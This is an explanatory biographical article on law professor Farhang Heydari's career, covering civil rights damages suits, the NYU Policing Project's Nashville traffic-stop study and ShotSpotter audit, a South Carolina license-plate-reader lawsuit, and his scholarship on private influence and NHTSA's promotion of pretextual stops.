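# Farhang Heydari: career in civil rights law, police reform and policing technology

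## Who is Farhang Heydari, and why did he leave civil rights litigation?

Farhang Heydari is an American law professor who studies policing, including how police use surveillance technology and artificial intelligence (AI). He began as a civil rights lawyer for people whom police or prosecutors had wronged. He then helped run the Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University (NYU) School of Law that works with communities, police and companies on the rules for policing. Since 2023 he has taught at Vanderbilt Law School. He has also sat on the Law Enforcement Subcommittee of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the president on AI.

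| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Editor-in-chief of the Columbia Law Review |
| 2011 | Graduates from Columbia Law School |
| After 2011 | Law clerk to two federal judges; then fellow and associate at the civil rights firm Neufeld Scheck & Brustin |
| From 2015 | Lecturer at Columbia Law School, alongside his other work |
| Before 2019 | Deputy director of the Policing Project |
| 2019–22 | First executive director of the Policing Project; afterwards its legal director, now a senior advisor |
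| Summer 2023 | Assistant professor at Vanderbilt Law School |
| About 2023 | Member of the NAIAC Law Enforcement Subcommittee |

Heydari's biographies do not date his clerkships or his years at the law firm, though the Policing Project's *Farhang Heydari* gives exact years for his time as executive director. Vanderbilt Law School's *Farhang Heydari Joins Vanderbilt Law Faculty* reports that Super Lawyers, a rating service for attorneys, listed him as a New York "Rising Star" in civil rights in 2017 and 2018. He was probably still in practice then or had only just left.

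### Training and clerkships

Heydari earned a government degree at Harvard in three years, then attended Columbia Law School. In February 2010 he became editor-in-chief of the Columbia Law Review. Students edit most American law journals, so the post gives a student unusual influence over what professors publish. The review chose 20 to 25 manuscripts a year from about 2,000 submissions, according to Columbia Law School's *Columbia Law Review Names New Board for 2010-11* (2010).

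He was already planning a career in public interest law. He told Columbia Law School Magazine (2010) that most people are willing to help others but are unsure how, and that "legal structures influence everything." He spent one law school summer in the immigration unit of the Legal Aid Society in New York and the next at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights litigation group. The programme for Columbia Law School's *Social Justice Honors Dinner* (2011) lists him as having done 141 hours of unpaid legal work for the American Civil Liberties Union and three other organisations. He also took part in a Columbia clinic on the consequences of mass incarceration, where students do legal work under supervision, and later returned to teach in it.

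Heydari then clerked for Judge Kimba Wood at the federal trial court in Manhattan and for Judge Diana Gribbon Motz at the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A clerk is a recent graduate who works for a judge, usually for a year, researching the law and helping to draft opinions.

### Damages suits at Neufeld Scheck & Brustin

Heydari joined a firm that Peter Neufeld, Barry Scheck and Johnnie Cochran had founded in 1998 under an earlier name. He started as a Cochran fellow and stayed as an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner. The fellowship honours Cochran, according to Neufeld Scheck & Brustin's *Johnnie L. Cochran, Jr. Civil Rights Fellowship*, and the firm represents individuals in suits against police and other officials. It takes few cases and assigns a team to each. Fellows join those teams at every stage of litigation, according to a recruitment flyer from NSBHF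 (2025), the firm's current name, though the terms may have been different in Heydari's day. Personal Democracy Forum's *Farhang Heydari*, a speaker's biography, describes his clients as people who were wrongfully convicted and other victims of police and prosecutorial misconduct. His biographies don't name any individual cases.

Plaintiffs bring suits of this kind under section 1983 of title 42 of the United States Code, which allows a person to sue a state or local official who has used public authority to violate that person's constitutional rights. These are civil claims for money, so a win does not send anyone to prison or overturn a conviction. A former prisoner normally has to get a conviction set aside before suing over it.

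Civil rights litigation is slow. LexisNexis' *$2.25 Million Settlement Resolves Ohio Federal Action* (2017) traces one suit, unconnected with Heydari, over a fatal shooting by Cleveland police. The case reached federal court in July 2012. In June 2014 the defendants asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. The judge refused in March 2015, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in August 2016. The parties settled for $2.25 million in January 2017, four and a half years after the case reached federal court, without a jury hearing the evidence.

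During discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This may be the most valuable stage in wrongful conviction work, because it gives lawyers access to police files that the defence never saw. In one case the firm took to trial, a federal jury found that officers in Washington, D.C., had fabricated evidence and hidden evidence that favoured the accused in a prosecution for a 1981 rape and murder. The city settled a day later for $16.65 million, according to NSBHF's *Nick Brustin*, and the firm said it would formally request an audit of old homicide cases.

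Many claims fail long before that point. *Democratic Policing* (2015), a law review article by Policing Project founder Barry Friedman and his NYU colleague Maria Ponomarenko, describes the obstacles over several pages. States are immune from these suits. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the injury. Individual officers have qualified immunity, so they are liable only for violating "clearly established" law. Suing is also expensive and slow, and most people whom an officer frisks or holds at the roadside try to shrug it off.

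When a plaintiff does win, the officer rarely pays. Governments indemnify most officers, so the cost of the judgment falls on taxpayers or an insurer.

A damages judgment also orders only a payment. It does not require a department to retrain or discipline anyone or to drop a tactic. A plaintiff who wants those changes needs an injunction, a court order to act or to stop acting, and the Supreme Court has made injunctions against police hard to get. In 1983 it ruled that a man whom Los Angeles officers had put in a chokehold could not seek an injunction against the department's use of the hold, because he had not shown with enough certainty that officers would do it to him again. The remaining option is a settlement in which the city agrees to reforms as well as a payment.

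### His reasons for leaving

Heydari explained why he left litigation years later, in a conversation with Vanderbilt students considering public interest careers, and Vanderbilt Law School's *Policing Accountability, Reform, and the Criminal Justice System* gives his account. Some of his firm's clients had spent decades in prison for crimes they did not commit, and in other cases the police had killed someone. "The money wasn't going to change their lives," he said. He had also come to think that the suits didn't change institutions, because "cities would rather pay the bill than do anything differently," and police departments would sooner let an insurer pay than fire an officer. He had built a second career on an alternative to litigation by the time he gave this account, so it may be neater than the decision was at the time.

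His point about the clients is hard to dispute. In November 2025 a federal jury in Rochester, New York, found Erie County liable for a wrongful conviction and awarded $80 million to the man's estate, because he had died before the verdict. WilmerHale (2025), one of the law firms that brought the case, called it the largest such jury verdict for an individual in US history. Compensation still has value, though. Heydari's old firm represented two men who won more than $43 million from Nassau County, New York, after spending nearly 18 years in prison for a murder that DNA evidence later showed they had not committed, and the money presumably made a difference to them.

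The research that Friedman and Ponomarenko cite mostly supports Heydari's claim that cities "would rather pay" than change. Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that a government may be content to pay damages if it values the benefits of aggressive policing more than the money. Joanna Schwartz found in 2010 that law enforcement agencies rarely keep track of the lawsuits against them. Heydari's phrase fits Levinson's explanation better, because a department that keeps no record of its lawsuits hasn't weighed the damages against the benefits. Better records might make the same suits more effective in such a department.

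A case from Windsor, Virginia, shows how little one person's lawsuit can achieve compared with other kinds of legal pressure. Two officers pepper-sprayed an Army lieutenant during a traffic stop in December 2020. He received $3,685 from his lawsuit, according to the Police Funding Database. The state attorney general investigated separately, and the town settled with that office by agreeing to more training and independent reviews of misconduct allegations.

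Some lawsuits do win reforms as well as money. In 2018 the city of Garfield Heights, Ohio, settled a police brutality suit for $80,000 and agreed to train all its active-duty officers on constitutional rights. Chandra Law's *Civil Rights & Constitutional Law* reports that the plaintiff's lawyers won the right to approve the training materials in advance, and that a judge could enforce the terms. Two years earlier the same lawyers had settled with Cleveland for $250,000 on behalf of a young man with Down syndrome. Chandra Law's *Cleveland to pay $250,000 to young man with Down syndrome* (2016) reports that during the suit they found the city had a policy of delaying officers' discipline until civil suits were over. Without the lawsuit the policy might have stayed hidden, but the policy also meant that suing could leave officers undisciplined for years. Heydari's former firm makes a broader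 claim for its own work, listing "important policy changes" among the results of its cases (NSBHF, 2024).

All of this comes from plaintiffs' lawyers describing their own successes. The two Ohio announcements date from the day of settlement, so they can't show whether officers behaved differently afterwards. They do show that a city will sometimes accept reforms as part of a settlement. Heydari's complaint therefore looks strong against suits that end only in a payment, but weaker against those in which the lawyers insist on reforms. These examples don't show how common the second kind of suit is.

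### Front-end and back-end accountability

He chose to join the Policing Project instead. He told the Vanderbilt students that it drew him because its staff meant to work with everybody, including the police. Few reformers took that approach in the period after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014.

The theory behind the approach comes from Friedman and Ponomarenko, who argue that American government normally requires democratic accountability, with officials making policy in public view and with public support. Policing mostly escapes this requirement. Legislatures long ago told the police to enforce the criminal law and left the methods to them, and courts step in when someone complains. This after-the-fact control, called back-end accountability, also includes discipline and civilian complaint boards as well as damages suits. Front-end accountability means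 public rules and public consent before the police adopt a practice. The consent can come through a statute, department rules that residents had a chance to comment on, or some other form of public input.

Automated license plate readers, which are cameras that record the plates of passing vehicles, with time and place, in a searchable database, show the difference. The Stanford Daily's *Legal scholar calls for regulation of data-driven surveillance in policing* (2025) reported an example from a lecture by Friedman. In March 2020, an officer in Westchester County, New York, stopped a driver, ostensibly for speeding. Friedman said the real reason was that software had marked the man as a drug trafficker based on his movements and criminal record. The police had partnered with a private AI company to trace drivers through a massive database of plate scans. Lawyers call such a stop pretextual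 because the officer cites a minor violation in order to investigate a crime.

On the back end, a driver in this position can act only after the stop, by asking a judge to exclude whatever the officer found or by suing. Either way, the court examines only that driver's stop. If the software's prediction was right, the driver had drugs in the car, and Friedman and Ponomarenko point out that judges in such hearings rarely see the false positives. Most of the other drivers in the database don't know they are in it. The court may never consider the cameras, because the Fourth Amendment limits them only if reading plates counts as a "search", which is doubtful under existing doctrine.

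On the front end, the debate happens before the police switch on the cameras. A city council might have to authorise them, or the department might publish draft rules, take comments and defend the final version. Those rules could set how long officers keep scans of people they don't suspect of anything, and whether an algorithm's tip is enough to prompt a stop. Someone would also have to ask whether the readers solve crimes and at what cost, which a judge deciding only whether a practice is constitutional has no reason to ask.

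The public might not get better rules this way, and Friedman and Ponomarenko concede much of the difficulty. Legislators gain little by regulating the police and fear looking soft on crime, while police unions are powerful in local politics. Maryland's legislature required reporting on the use of SWAT teams, the heavily armed police units, only after officers had raided a small-town mayor's home by mistake and shot his two dogs. Most American forces have 25 officers or fewer and could hardly run a full rulemaking process. A campaign for police rulemaking in the 1960s and 1970s achieved little despite the support of a presidential commission.

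They reply that it can work elsewhere, since British police operate under a detailed statute and codes open to public comment, and that American government requires democratic control whether or not it is convenient. Their evidence that public participation improves policing is thinner. It comes largely from Los Angeles and Cincinnati, where police worked more closely with residents and crime fell, but neither city was testing formal public rules. The Cincinnati example also mixes the two kinds of accountability, because police there began working with residents as part of a court-supervised settlement.

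## What did he do at the NYU Policing Project?

Heydari went from deputy director to executive director of the Policing Project in 2019, then became legal director in 2022 and later a senior advisor. According to a biography from his years as executive director, he ran the Project's daily operations and strategy and led its work on police technology, including its dealings with companies. As legal director, he oversaw its lawsuits and continued to lead its technology work.

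Heydari managed the Policing Project and also spoke to the press about technology, but its public voice has often been Barry Friedman, who founded it in 2015 and is its faculty director. Friedman sat on a technology company's ethics board for the Project, and Chatlani interviewed him on public radio about the Project's best-known study, on traffic stops in Nashville.

The Policing Project says that its staff doubled and its budget tripled during Heydari's three years as executive director, but it gives no starting figures. After police killed George Floyd in May 2020, during his tenure, Heydari told the trade magazine Government Technology that he saw more chance for change than at any time in his life. The shift in public opinion after the killing probably accounts for some of the growth. The magazine put him on its Top 25 list in 2021.

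### Working with police and vendors

Front-end accountability is hard to achieve without police cooperation. Heydari told students at Vanderbilt Law School that officers are "kind of insular" and take the same words differently when they come from other police. The Project therefore tried to involve rank-and-file officers early and change its proposals in response to their feedback. According to a Policing Project overview of its work, its advisory board in June 2020 included the police chiefs of Houston and Tucson, a police union lawyer, the head of a national civil rights coalition, and the chief executives of two police technology companies, ShotSpotter and Mark43.

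One reason for working with companies was that a change to one product can reach many police departments at once. The United States has about 18,000 departments but only a few major technology companies that specialise in serving them, according to NYU Law's *Can law enforcement be both tech-driven and just?* (2019). Axon, which makes body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. Friedman was a member, and the Project staffed it. The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon decided to leave it out. Heydari hoped that if police and residents asked vendors about bias and privacy before a purchase, companies might "actually compete over being the most ethical."

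The Policing Project also published a framework for judging police technology. It starts with the problem that a tool is meant to solve and how certain the benefit is. A tool with no concrete benefit fails the test. Otherwise, the analysis goes on to harms, such as lost privacy or racial disparities, and to practical matters such as training.

### Traffic stops in Nashville

The Project applied the same reasoning to an ordinary police tactic, the traffic stop, in Nashville, Tennessee. Police there had for years stopped large numbers of drivers in high-crime areas to deter crime or to find suspects and contraband. In October 2016 a community group called Gideon's Army published a study of stops between 2011 and 2015. It found that each year officers made more stops of Black drivers than the city had Black residents of driving age. The department replied that its officers went where the crime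 was. In February 2017 an officer shot and killed a Black man, Jocques Clemmons, after trying to pull him over, and that year Mayor Megan Barry asked the Policing Project for help.

The Policing Project's *An Assessment of Traffic Stops and Policing Strategies in Nashville* (2018) describes what followed. The Project's staff met dozens of residents, the police chief and representatives of two police associations. They proposed studying the costs and benefits of traffic stops and forming a steering committee of residents to lead a public conversation about policing. A change of mayor put the conversation on hold, but the study went ahead. The Project's best-known success thus came mainly from data and persuasion, with little of the public decision-making that its theory calls for.

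The police supplied their records, and researchers at the Stanford Computational Policy Lab analysed them. Project staff met the researchers weekly through the spring and summer of 2018. They also rode along with officers and held two rounds of focus groups with officers and commanders. Heydari's own role is hard to determine. The Stanford team thanked him, Friedman and others for feedback, and gave special thanks to Maria Ponomarenko.

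Nashville police made about 246,000 stops in 2017, roughly one for every two residents of driving age. They stopped Black drivers 44% more often than white drivers, relative to population. The gap was 68% for non-moving violations, such as a broken tail light or an expired registration.

The department's explanation was partly right. Officers made similar numbers of stops in white and non-white areas with similar crime rates. But when the researchers compared drivers within the same police zone, Black drivers still faced 37% more non-moving stops. Bias could explain the gap, as could poorer residents driving older cars with more faults, but the researchers did not determine which was the cause.

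The more important question was whether the stops reduced crime. Between 2014 and 2017 the rate of stops fell by more than 40%, while serious crime stayed roughly level. Something else, such as a better economy, might have held crime down over those years, so the team also looked at 2017 week by week, across some 2,000 small areas of the city. Commanders generally met on Fridays to plan the next week's deployments, so the researchers controlled for the previous week's crimes and stops and treated the remaining variation in stops as random. If stops deterred crime, an area should have had less crime in weeks when officers made more stops there.

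The researchers found no such drop. In their main model, crime was about 3% higher for each standard deviation (a typical week-to-week swing) of extra stops, though the result was not statistically significant in another version. Stops are unlikely to cause burglaries, so the model probably left something out, as the Stanford team acknowledged. Commanders may have sent officers where they expected trouble, which could hide a modest deterrent effect. The study is strong evidence against a large benefit from mass stops but weaker evidence against a small one.

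The stops also had few direct results. About 2% of those for non-moving violations led to a custodial arrest or the discovery of contraband, compared with 16% of stops in which officers had reasonable suspicion of a crime. The Project didn't put a dollar value on drivers' lost time or the damage to trust, arguing that it didn't need to because a tactic with no identifiable benefit doesn't justify any harm.

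It recommended fewer stops, an official acknowledgement of the burden on Black residents, and a move towards officers who stay in one neighbourhood and get to know it. Police Chief Steve Anderson said the department couldn't ignore every non-moving violation but would shift towards community work that did not make stops a priority, iNFOnews reported.

### Did stops really fall by 95%?

Heydari says that stops in Nashville then fell by roughly 95% without a corresponding rise in crime. In the yearly totals below, the 2012 figure comes from Metro Nashville (the city government), the 2017 figure from the Stanford analysis, and the later figures from WPLN News' *Nashville police report major drop in traffic stops*. WPLN gives the last figure for "last year", which appears to mean 2020.

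| Year | Traffic stops | Fall since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 445,000 | – |
| 2017 | about 246,000 | 45% |
| 2018 | 204,400 | 54% |
| 2019 | 55,667 | 87% |
| 2020 | about 31,520 | 93% |

Heydari's figure is close only if the decline is measured from the 2012 peak, and nearly half of that decline came before the Policing Project's study. Stops fell 87% from 2017 to 2020, probably in part because of the pandemic. The researchers who did the analysis give a lower figure in the Computational Policy Lab's *Open Policing Project*, roughly 75%, which fits the 2019 total. Stops have since risen. An undated NewsChannel 5 report, *Nashville police ramp up traffic enforcement as DUI case highlights dangers*, gives 38,812 stops for part of one year, up 24% from the same period a year earlier.

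Even by the smaller figures, stops fell hugely, but the timing makes it hard to say how much of the drop the Project caused. In *Traffic Safety Impacts of Reduced Police–motorist Interactions*, Chaudhary, Tison and Solomon (2026) calculate that average monthly stops fell by 88%, starting in August 2018. The Project didn't present its report until November. An officer had shot and killed another Black man, Daniel Hambrick, during a traffic stop on 26 July, and public anger may have led officers to make fewer stops. Commanders had also been talking to the Project for months by then and may have acted before it published anything.

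The Project's influence is clearest in police training. In 2016 the academy taught recruits to ask stopped drivers for permission to search, with a slide that read "GET A YES ANSWER." WPLN reports that after the Project's findings, the department completely rewrote the course to focus on unsafe driving.

The Computational Policy Lab supports Heydari on crime, reporting that the drop in stops was not associated with a rise in serious offences. This assessment comes from the study's own team and doesn't compare Nashville with similar cities that kept stopping drivers. More recent counts don't settle the matter either, because they come from years after the change. Nashville recorded 8,468 violent crimes in 2024 and 5,023 in the first eight months of 2025, a lower monthly rate, according to Axios' *New public safety dashboard lets Nashville residents track crime stats* (2025). The evidence shows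 that the city could cut stops drastically without an obvious surge in crime, but not that crime would have been the same if the stops had continued.

The other risk, which the Stanford team had warned about, was to road safety. Chaudhary and colleagues compared crashes up to February 2020 with a projection that assumed no drop in stops. They found no significant increase in fatal or injury crashes in Nashville. Total crashes were 3% higher than projected, and speed-related crashes were 10% lower. Serious crashes rose in Minneapolis and Philadelphia after similar declines in stops, but those declines coincided with the pandemic.

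Although police made fewer stops, Black drivers were still more likely than white drivers to be stopped and searched in each year that WPLN examined. But they had far fewer encounters with police overall, which was what the Project had mainly asked for.

### The ShotSpotter audit

Heydari was executive director when the Project took on its first paid audit of a technology company. The company, ShotSpotter, sells a system that detects the sound of gunfire, and nearly 100 American jurisdictions were using it by 2019. Toronto's police decided against it that February, after critics raised privacy concerns and other objections. ShotSpotter asked the Project how to address such concerns, and the Project suggested an audit.

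The Policing Project's *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.'s Gunshot Detection Technology* (2020, first released in July 2019) describes how the system works. Microphone sensors on buildings and lampposts listen constantly, and software picks out sudden loud sounds. If at least three sensors detect one at the same time, the system can alert a reviewer at the company, who listens to a short clip and decides whether to notify the police. Each sensor kept 72 hours of audio so that staff could search for gunshots the system had missed. The worry was that police might use that audio to listen to people's conversations.

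The auditors read internal documents, visited the company's headquarters and interviewed staff. They judged the risk of voice surveillance "extremely low" in practice and made 11 recommendations to reduce it further. The company agreed to store 30 hours of audio instead of 72, to keep exact sensor locations from the police and to fight subpoenas for extra recordings. It also agreed to require a supervisor's approval for downloads longer than a minute.

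The auditors wrote that the company had adopted all 11 proposals with slight modifications. ABA Journal's *Gunshot detection technology company voluntarily submitted itself for an audit* (2020) counts one as refused, the proposal to avoid sensitive sites such as clinics and schools. The company promised only reasonable efforts to avoid them, because a ban would have left gaps in coverage. "Refused" describes that response more accurately than "adopted", but the company did make the other changes and bore their cost.

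The audit was almost entirely about privacy. The auditors did not test how often the system mistakes other noises for gunfire, or examine how courts use its reports as evidence. Under the Project's own framework, the first step is to establish whether a tool works. The Project was studying ShotSpotter's costs and benefits separately in St. Louis County, Missouri.

Heydari told ABA Journal that certification can "whitewash" a technology or company, that the Project was not giving a "stamp of approval", and that the audit left questions about the product's effectiveness unanswered. Buyers and police could still treat the audit as an endorsement. ShotSpotter brought it to Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission when the company's contract came up for review, and it helped the company win approval. In a 2026 policy document, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) says it added the "extremely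 low" finding to its language on ShotSpotter's disparate impact (unequal effects on different groups). The auditors had said explicitly that they had not evaluated civil rights concerns beyond privacy.

Those other concerns turned out to be serious. Chicago's inspector general questioned the system's operational value in 2021 and found that it led to more stop-and-frisk searches in some neighbourhoods, according to Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union.

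### The dispute over company money

ShotSpotter paid the Project for its time and travel on the audit. The company had also given the Project unrestricted funding since 2018, and its chief executive sat on the Project's advisory board. The Project disclosed this in the audit, and said that it had complete control over the contents and that the company checked only for factual errors.

That did not satisfy a coalition of NYU law students. In April 2022, with support from the activist group Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, they published a statement accusing the Project of working to "sanitize and legitimize" police surveillance. They wanted it to refuse money from police agencies and from companies that profit from policing. Zarook (2022), in *The NYU Policing Project's Dirty Money Dilemma*, names ShotSpotter, Axon and Mark43 among the Project's partners and funders but gives no sums. Shakeer Rahman,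 an organiser with the activist group, compared the arrangement to coal companies paying professors to write climate rules.

Friedman replied in an email that calling the Project pro-surveillance was "both wrong and hurtful". He pointed to its audit of a surveillance plane over Baltimore, which he said had helped persuade federal courts that the programme was unconstitutional. He also cited a lawsuit against Oregon over an intelligence centre that had monitored protesters. He added that some of the Project's corporate money came from companies' philanthropic arms that had nothing to do with police technology. In a separate comment he said the Project disclosed its funders and asked people to judge its research on the merits. The activists answered that he had not addressed their objections about ShotSpotter and Axon.

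Friedman's examples show that the Project was willing to oppose surveillance, and Axon's decision on face recognition shows that a company could listen to unwelcome advice. But disclosure doesn't fix the problem with the ShotSpotter audit, where a paying company asked for a review of privacy and the Project left out accuracy. An auditor can be honest about what it reviewed and still help a client by leaving out a harder question. The criticism applies to Heydari's own work because he led the Project's dealings with companies, though Zarook's article does not mention him.

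### The South Carolina license plate lawsuit

In April 2023 the Project and local lawyers sued the South Carolina State Law Enforcement Division (SLED), which runs a statewide database fed by automated license plate readers. They brought the case (SCPIF v. SLED) on behalf of a nonprofit and a resident, John Sloan. As legal director, Heydari was probably responsible for the case, but Friedman is the only Project lawyer listed on the complaint.

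The South Carolina Public Interest Foundation's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2023) asks a court to declare the database unlawful and stop SLED from running it. Unlike Heydari's earlier suits, it seeks no damages. The plaintiffs argued that a state agency has only the powers the legislature gives it, and did not rely on the Fourth Amendment. South Carolina has statutes authorising databases of DNA, fingerprints and gang members, but none that mentions plate readers.

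The complaint has two fallback arguments. First, if a general law on criminal investigations did permit the database, that law would be unconstitutional because it would give SLED too much unguided discretion. Second, even if the law were valid, SLED would still have to hold hearings and take public comment before it set binding rules for the system. SLED had used an internal policy instead.

SLED received more than 150 million plate scans in 2021 and keeps each one for three years. At least 99 agencies can search them without any evidence of wrongdoing. During discovery, the plaintiffs confirmed that the database held over 431 million records, of which 99.8% had no known connection to crime when SLED stored them, according to the Policing Project's *South Carolinians ask state court to strike down unauthorized mass surveillance program* (2025). Those records could still be useful, because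 police may not know which scan matters until someone reports a crime.

The plaintiffs first asked the state Supreme Court to take the case directly, but it declined. In December 2023, the trial court judge refused to drop SLED's chief as a defendant (Napora, 2025, *South Carolina Public Interest Foundation v. South Carolina State Law Enforcement*). But in May 2025 the judge granted SLED summary judgment, ruling that existing laws gave it implicit authority to run the programme.

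The plaintiffs filed their brief in the state Court of Appeals on 1 May 2026, according to the Policing Project's *South Carolinians Ask State Appeals Court* (2026). They argue that those laws cover information about crimes and people connected to them, not the movements of everyone else. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed its own brief later that month. Its summary of the brief, *SC Public Interest Foundation v. State Law Enforcement Division* (Bondank-Harmon and Cavedon, 2026), points out that SLED itself decides who may search the database and how long to keep the records.

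A win would not necessarily give drivers more privacy. The Policing Project's *SCPIF v. SLED* says the case is only about whether a police agency can create a plate reader programme without the legislature's approval, not whether the programme is wise. Lawmakers could respond by approving the same database with the same three-year limit, but they would have to do it in a public vote.

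## What does he teach and write as a law professor?

Heydari taught part-time for years before he became a full-time academic. He taught courses on civil rights litigation and mass incarceration at Columbia Law School, according to a biography from his Policing Project years. Lawfare's biography lists him as an adjunct professor at NYU while he ran the Project. Vanderbilt Law School hired him in 2023 to teach criminal law, criminal procedure and courses on policing. A later, undated Vanderbilt account of a talk he gave to students still describes him as an assistant professor. In April 2025 the school named him one of five winners of that year's Hall-Hartman Awards for Outstanding Teaching, which depend on a student poll.

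He told the Vanderbilt students that law schools can give communities nonpartisan legal help, for example by drafting model statutes or explaining when a pretextual stop is unlawful and how to document it. His articles mostly examine influences on policing that voters rarely see, such as the companies that sell surveillance tools, the donors who pay for them and the federal officials who train local police.

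### A certificate for police technology

The proposal to certify police technology grew out of the Policing Project's dealings with companies. With a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Heydari and three colleagues spent most of a year on the idea and spoke to more than 50 people from civil society, government and industry. *Policing Police Tech* (Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, 2022) starts from the lack of law on these products. New ones appear faster than legislatures can write rules for them, and lawmakers often don't know what the police are using. Vendors then compete to sell ever more intrusive tools, often with little proof that the tools work.

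The article opens with Baltimore, which announced a network of street cameras called CitiWatch in 2005. Officials held public hearings and the police adopted a surveillance policy, which helped win over residents worried about privacy. In 2015 Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died after being in a police van, and riots followed. Soon afterwards, without telling the public, the police began flying planes with cameras that could follow people across the city. When journalists exposed the flights in August 2016, the department said they were merely an extension of CitiWatch. Baltimore had done much of what front-end accountability requires, yet the flights began without public debate.

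The authors suggest a form of soft law, meaning standards that influence conduct without binding anyone. An independent certifier, either a government body or a nonprofit, would review each product and award a mark like the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. It would assess whether the tool works and how it affects privacy, racial justice, and civil rights and liberties. It might also approve a product only for certain uses. For example, it could approve Baltimore's cameras as ordinary street cameras but not as part of an aerial system. This review would be much broader than the Project's privacy audit of ShotSpotter.

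Certification could make binding law easier to pass. Lawmakers would have independent information and wouldn't need their own technical experts, and vendors would have a commercial reason to build in safeguards. But a legislature might decide that a certified product needs no further rules, and a police department might treat certification as permission to buy. Voters also wouldn't directly choose the certifier, which could fall under the influence of the industry it reviews. Friedman and colleagues think careful design could reduce these dangers but concede it is unclear whether the scheme would work in practice. They recommend it only for "serious consideration", alongside other controls.

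Their caution seems right, because even that narrow audit had helped ShotSpotter in Oakland, and a certificate would presumably be a better sales tool. Baltimore is also an awkward example for the proposal, because a certificate covering only street cameras would not have stopped a department willing to fly planes in secret, unless some law required the police to stay within the certified uses.

### Private money and private data

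In *The Private Role in Public Safety* (2022), Heydari looks at private influence on policing more generally, arguing that it is unavoidable and can do good as well as harm. Residents who report crimes influence what officers do, companies hold phone location data that investigators want, and philanthropists pay for equipment. Mary Fan reviewed the article in 2023 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work.

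Fan uses Baltimore's planes to show how private money can avoid public oversight. A Texas billionaire promised to pay for a $3.7 million pilot in which three planes would record 90% of the city. The police had kept the programme's funding secret by passing it through a charitable foundation, and even the foundation's director did not know what the money was for. A city council normally controls the police through the budget, but Baltimore's council had no spending to vote on because the money was private.

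Heydari proposes what he calls parity, meaning that regulators should look at the harm a practice does, whether public or private actors carry it out. He suggests that whoever approves the police budget should also approve private donations above a set size, and that open records laws should cover contractors the police pay, including with donated money. He would also apply some oversight to community groups that work to prevent violence. He sees promise in these groups but warns that one organisation's claim to speak for a neighbourhood can hide disagreements among its residents.

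Fan mainly doubts Heydari's reading of Carpenter v. United States, the Supreme Court decision that requires police to get a warrant for a person's phone location records. He sees it as a step towards parity because it protects data that a private company holds. Fan finds this puzzling because the warrant rule applies only when the government wants the data, and the Fourth Amendment leaves the company free to track its customers for its own purposes. Her objection limits what parity can achieve through the courts, but it doesn't affect his proposals on donations and records, which legislatures could adopt.

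### How a road safety agency came to promote crime-fighting stops

His most detailed article, *The Invisible Driver of Policing* (Heydari, 2024), traces part of the popularity of pretextual stops to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency best known for crash test dummies and five-star car ratings. He found that for about three decades the agency also ran or paid for programmes that taught local police to use traffic stops against crime.

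Congress set up NHTSA in 1970 with two main powers. It could order carmakers to install safety equipment, and it could help states run programmes to improve how people drive. Observers expected the power over carmakers to matter more, and at first it did. Early rules required steering assemblies that collapse in a crash and seats that stay anchored to the floor. By one estimate, the rules that NHTSA began before 1974 had saved hundreds of thousands of lives by the early 2000s.

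NHTSA then tried to require protection that worked without the driver's help, such as airbags, because many drivers did not wear seat belts. Court rulings, industry objections and the Reagan administration's attempt to repeal the rule delayed it for 15 years. The version issued in the mid-1980s let carmakers avoid installing airbags if two-thirds of the states passed seat belt laws, which the police would enforce. NHTSA wrote few ambitious rules after that. It relied on recalls, although vehicle defects cause less than 1% of crashes, and increasingly on changing drivers' behaviour.

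By the early 1990s NHTSA needed the police more than ever. Road deaths had begun to rise again and the agency's budget was tight. Traffic officials feared that departments would move officers from the roads to violent crime, and many officers did not consider traffic enforcement "real police work". NHTSA responded by presenting the traffic stop as a way to catch criminals. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in Whren v. United States that a stop for a genuine traffic violation is lawful whatever the officer's real motive. A few months later NHTSA brought together police leaders and researchers, who endorsed using stops both to improve safety and to fight crime.

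NHTSA paid for a handbook that promised police "Two for the Price of One". In its own guidance, the agency told officers to trust their "gut feelings" and to watch for drivers who seemed nervous, avoided eye contact or were "too polite and accepting". Those criteria could cover almost anyone. In Savannah, Georgia, police planned to double traffic stops in the test areas of an NHTSA-supported study, but the researchers consulted the agency and persuaded the police to quadruple the stops.

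The case for stops changed with the politics of the time:

| Period | What NHTSA and its partners promoted stops for |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Catching drug traffickers, robbers and murderers |
| Around 2000 | Better community relations, amid complaints of racial profiling |
| After September 2001 | Finding terrorists |
| From 2008 | Data-driven policing of places with crime and crashes |
| 2021 | "Engagement" with residents |

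The 2008 programme, Data-Driven Approaches to Crime and Traffic Safety (DDACTS), was the most influential. It teaches police to map where crimes and crashes cluster and to make highly visible traffic stops there. NHTSA paid private police associations to promote the method and run the training, rather than requiring departments to adopt it in return for federal money. By September 2021, 871 agencies had taken the course. States could also spend federal highway safety money on police patrols, some of which had targets, such as three stops an hour in Arkansas.

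Nashville, where the Policing Project later studied traffic stops, was one of the original DDACTS pilot sites. By 2012 its police were making more than 700 stops a year for every 1,000 residents, about seven times the national average.

### Did the stops make anyone safer?

NHTSA never published an evaluation of these programmes, so Heydari had to gather evidence from local studies and police statistics. The evidence on road safety is mixed. Several studies found that police presence on highways reduces crashes, but another found no link between the number of stops and deaths. One of the few rigorous studies of DDACTS found that collisions fell significantly in the target areas of Shawnee, Kansas.

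Some of his counterexamples are weak. He notes that crash rates in Idaho rose for three years after the state adopted DDACTS training, but he doesn't compare Idaho with other states. He also cites a 15% rise in accidents in the DDACTS zone of Evesham, New Jersey, between 2017 and 2019, though he acknowledges in a footnote a net fall over five years.

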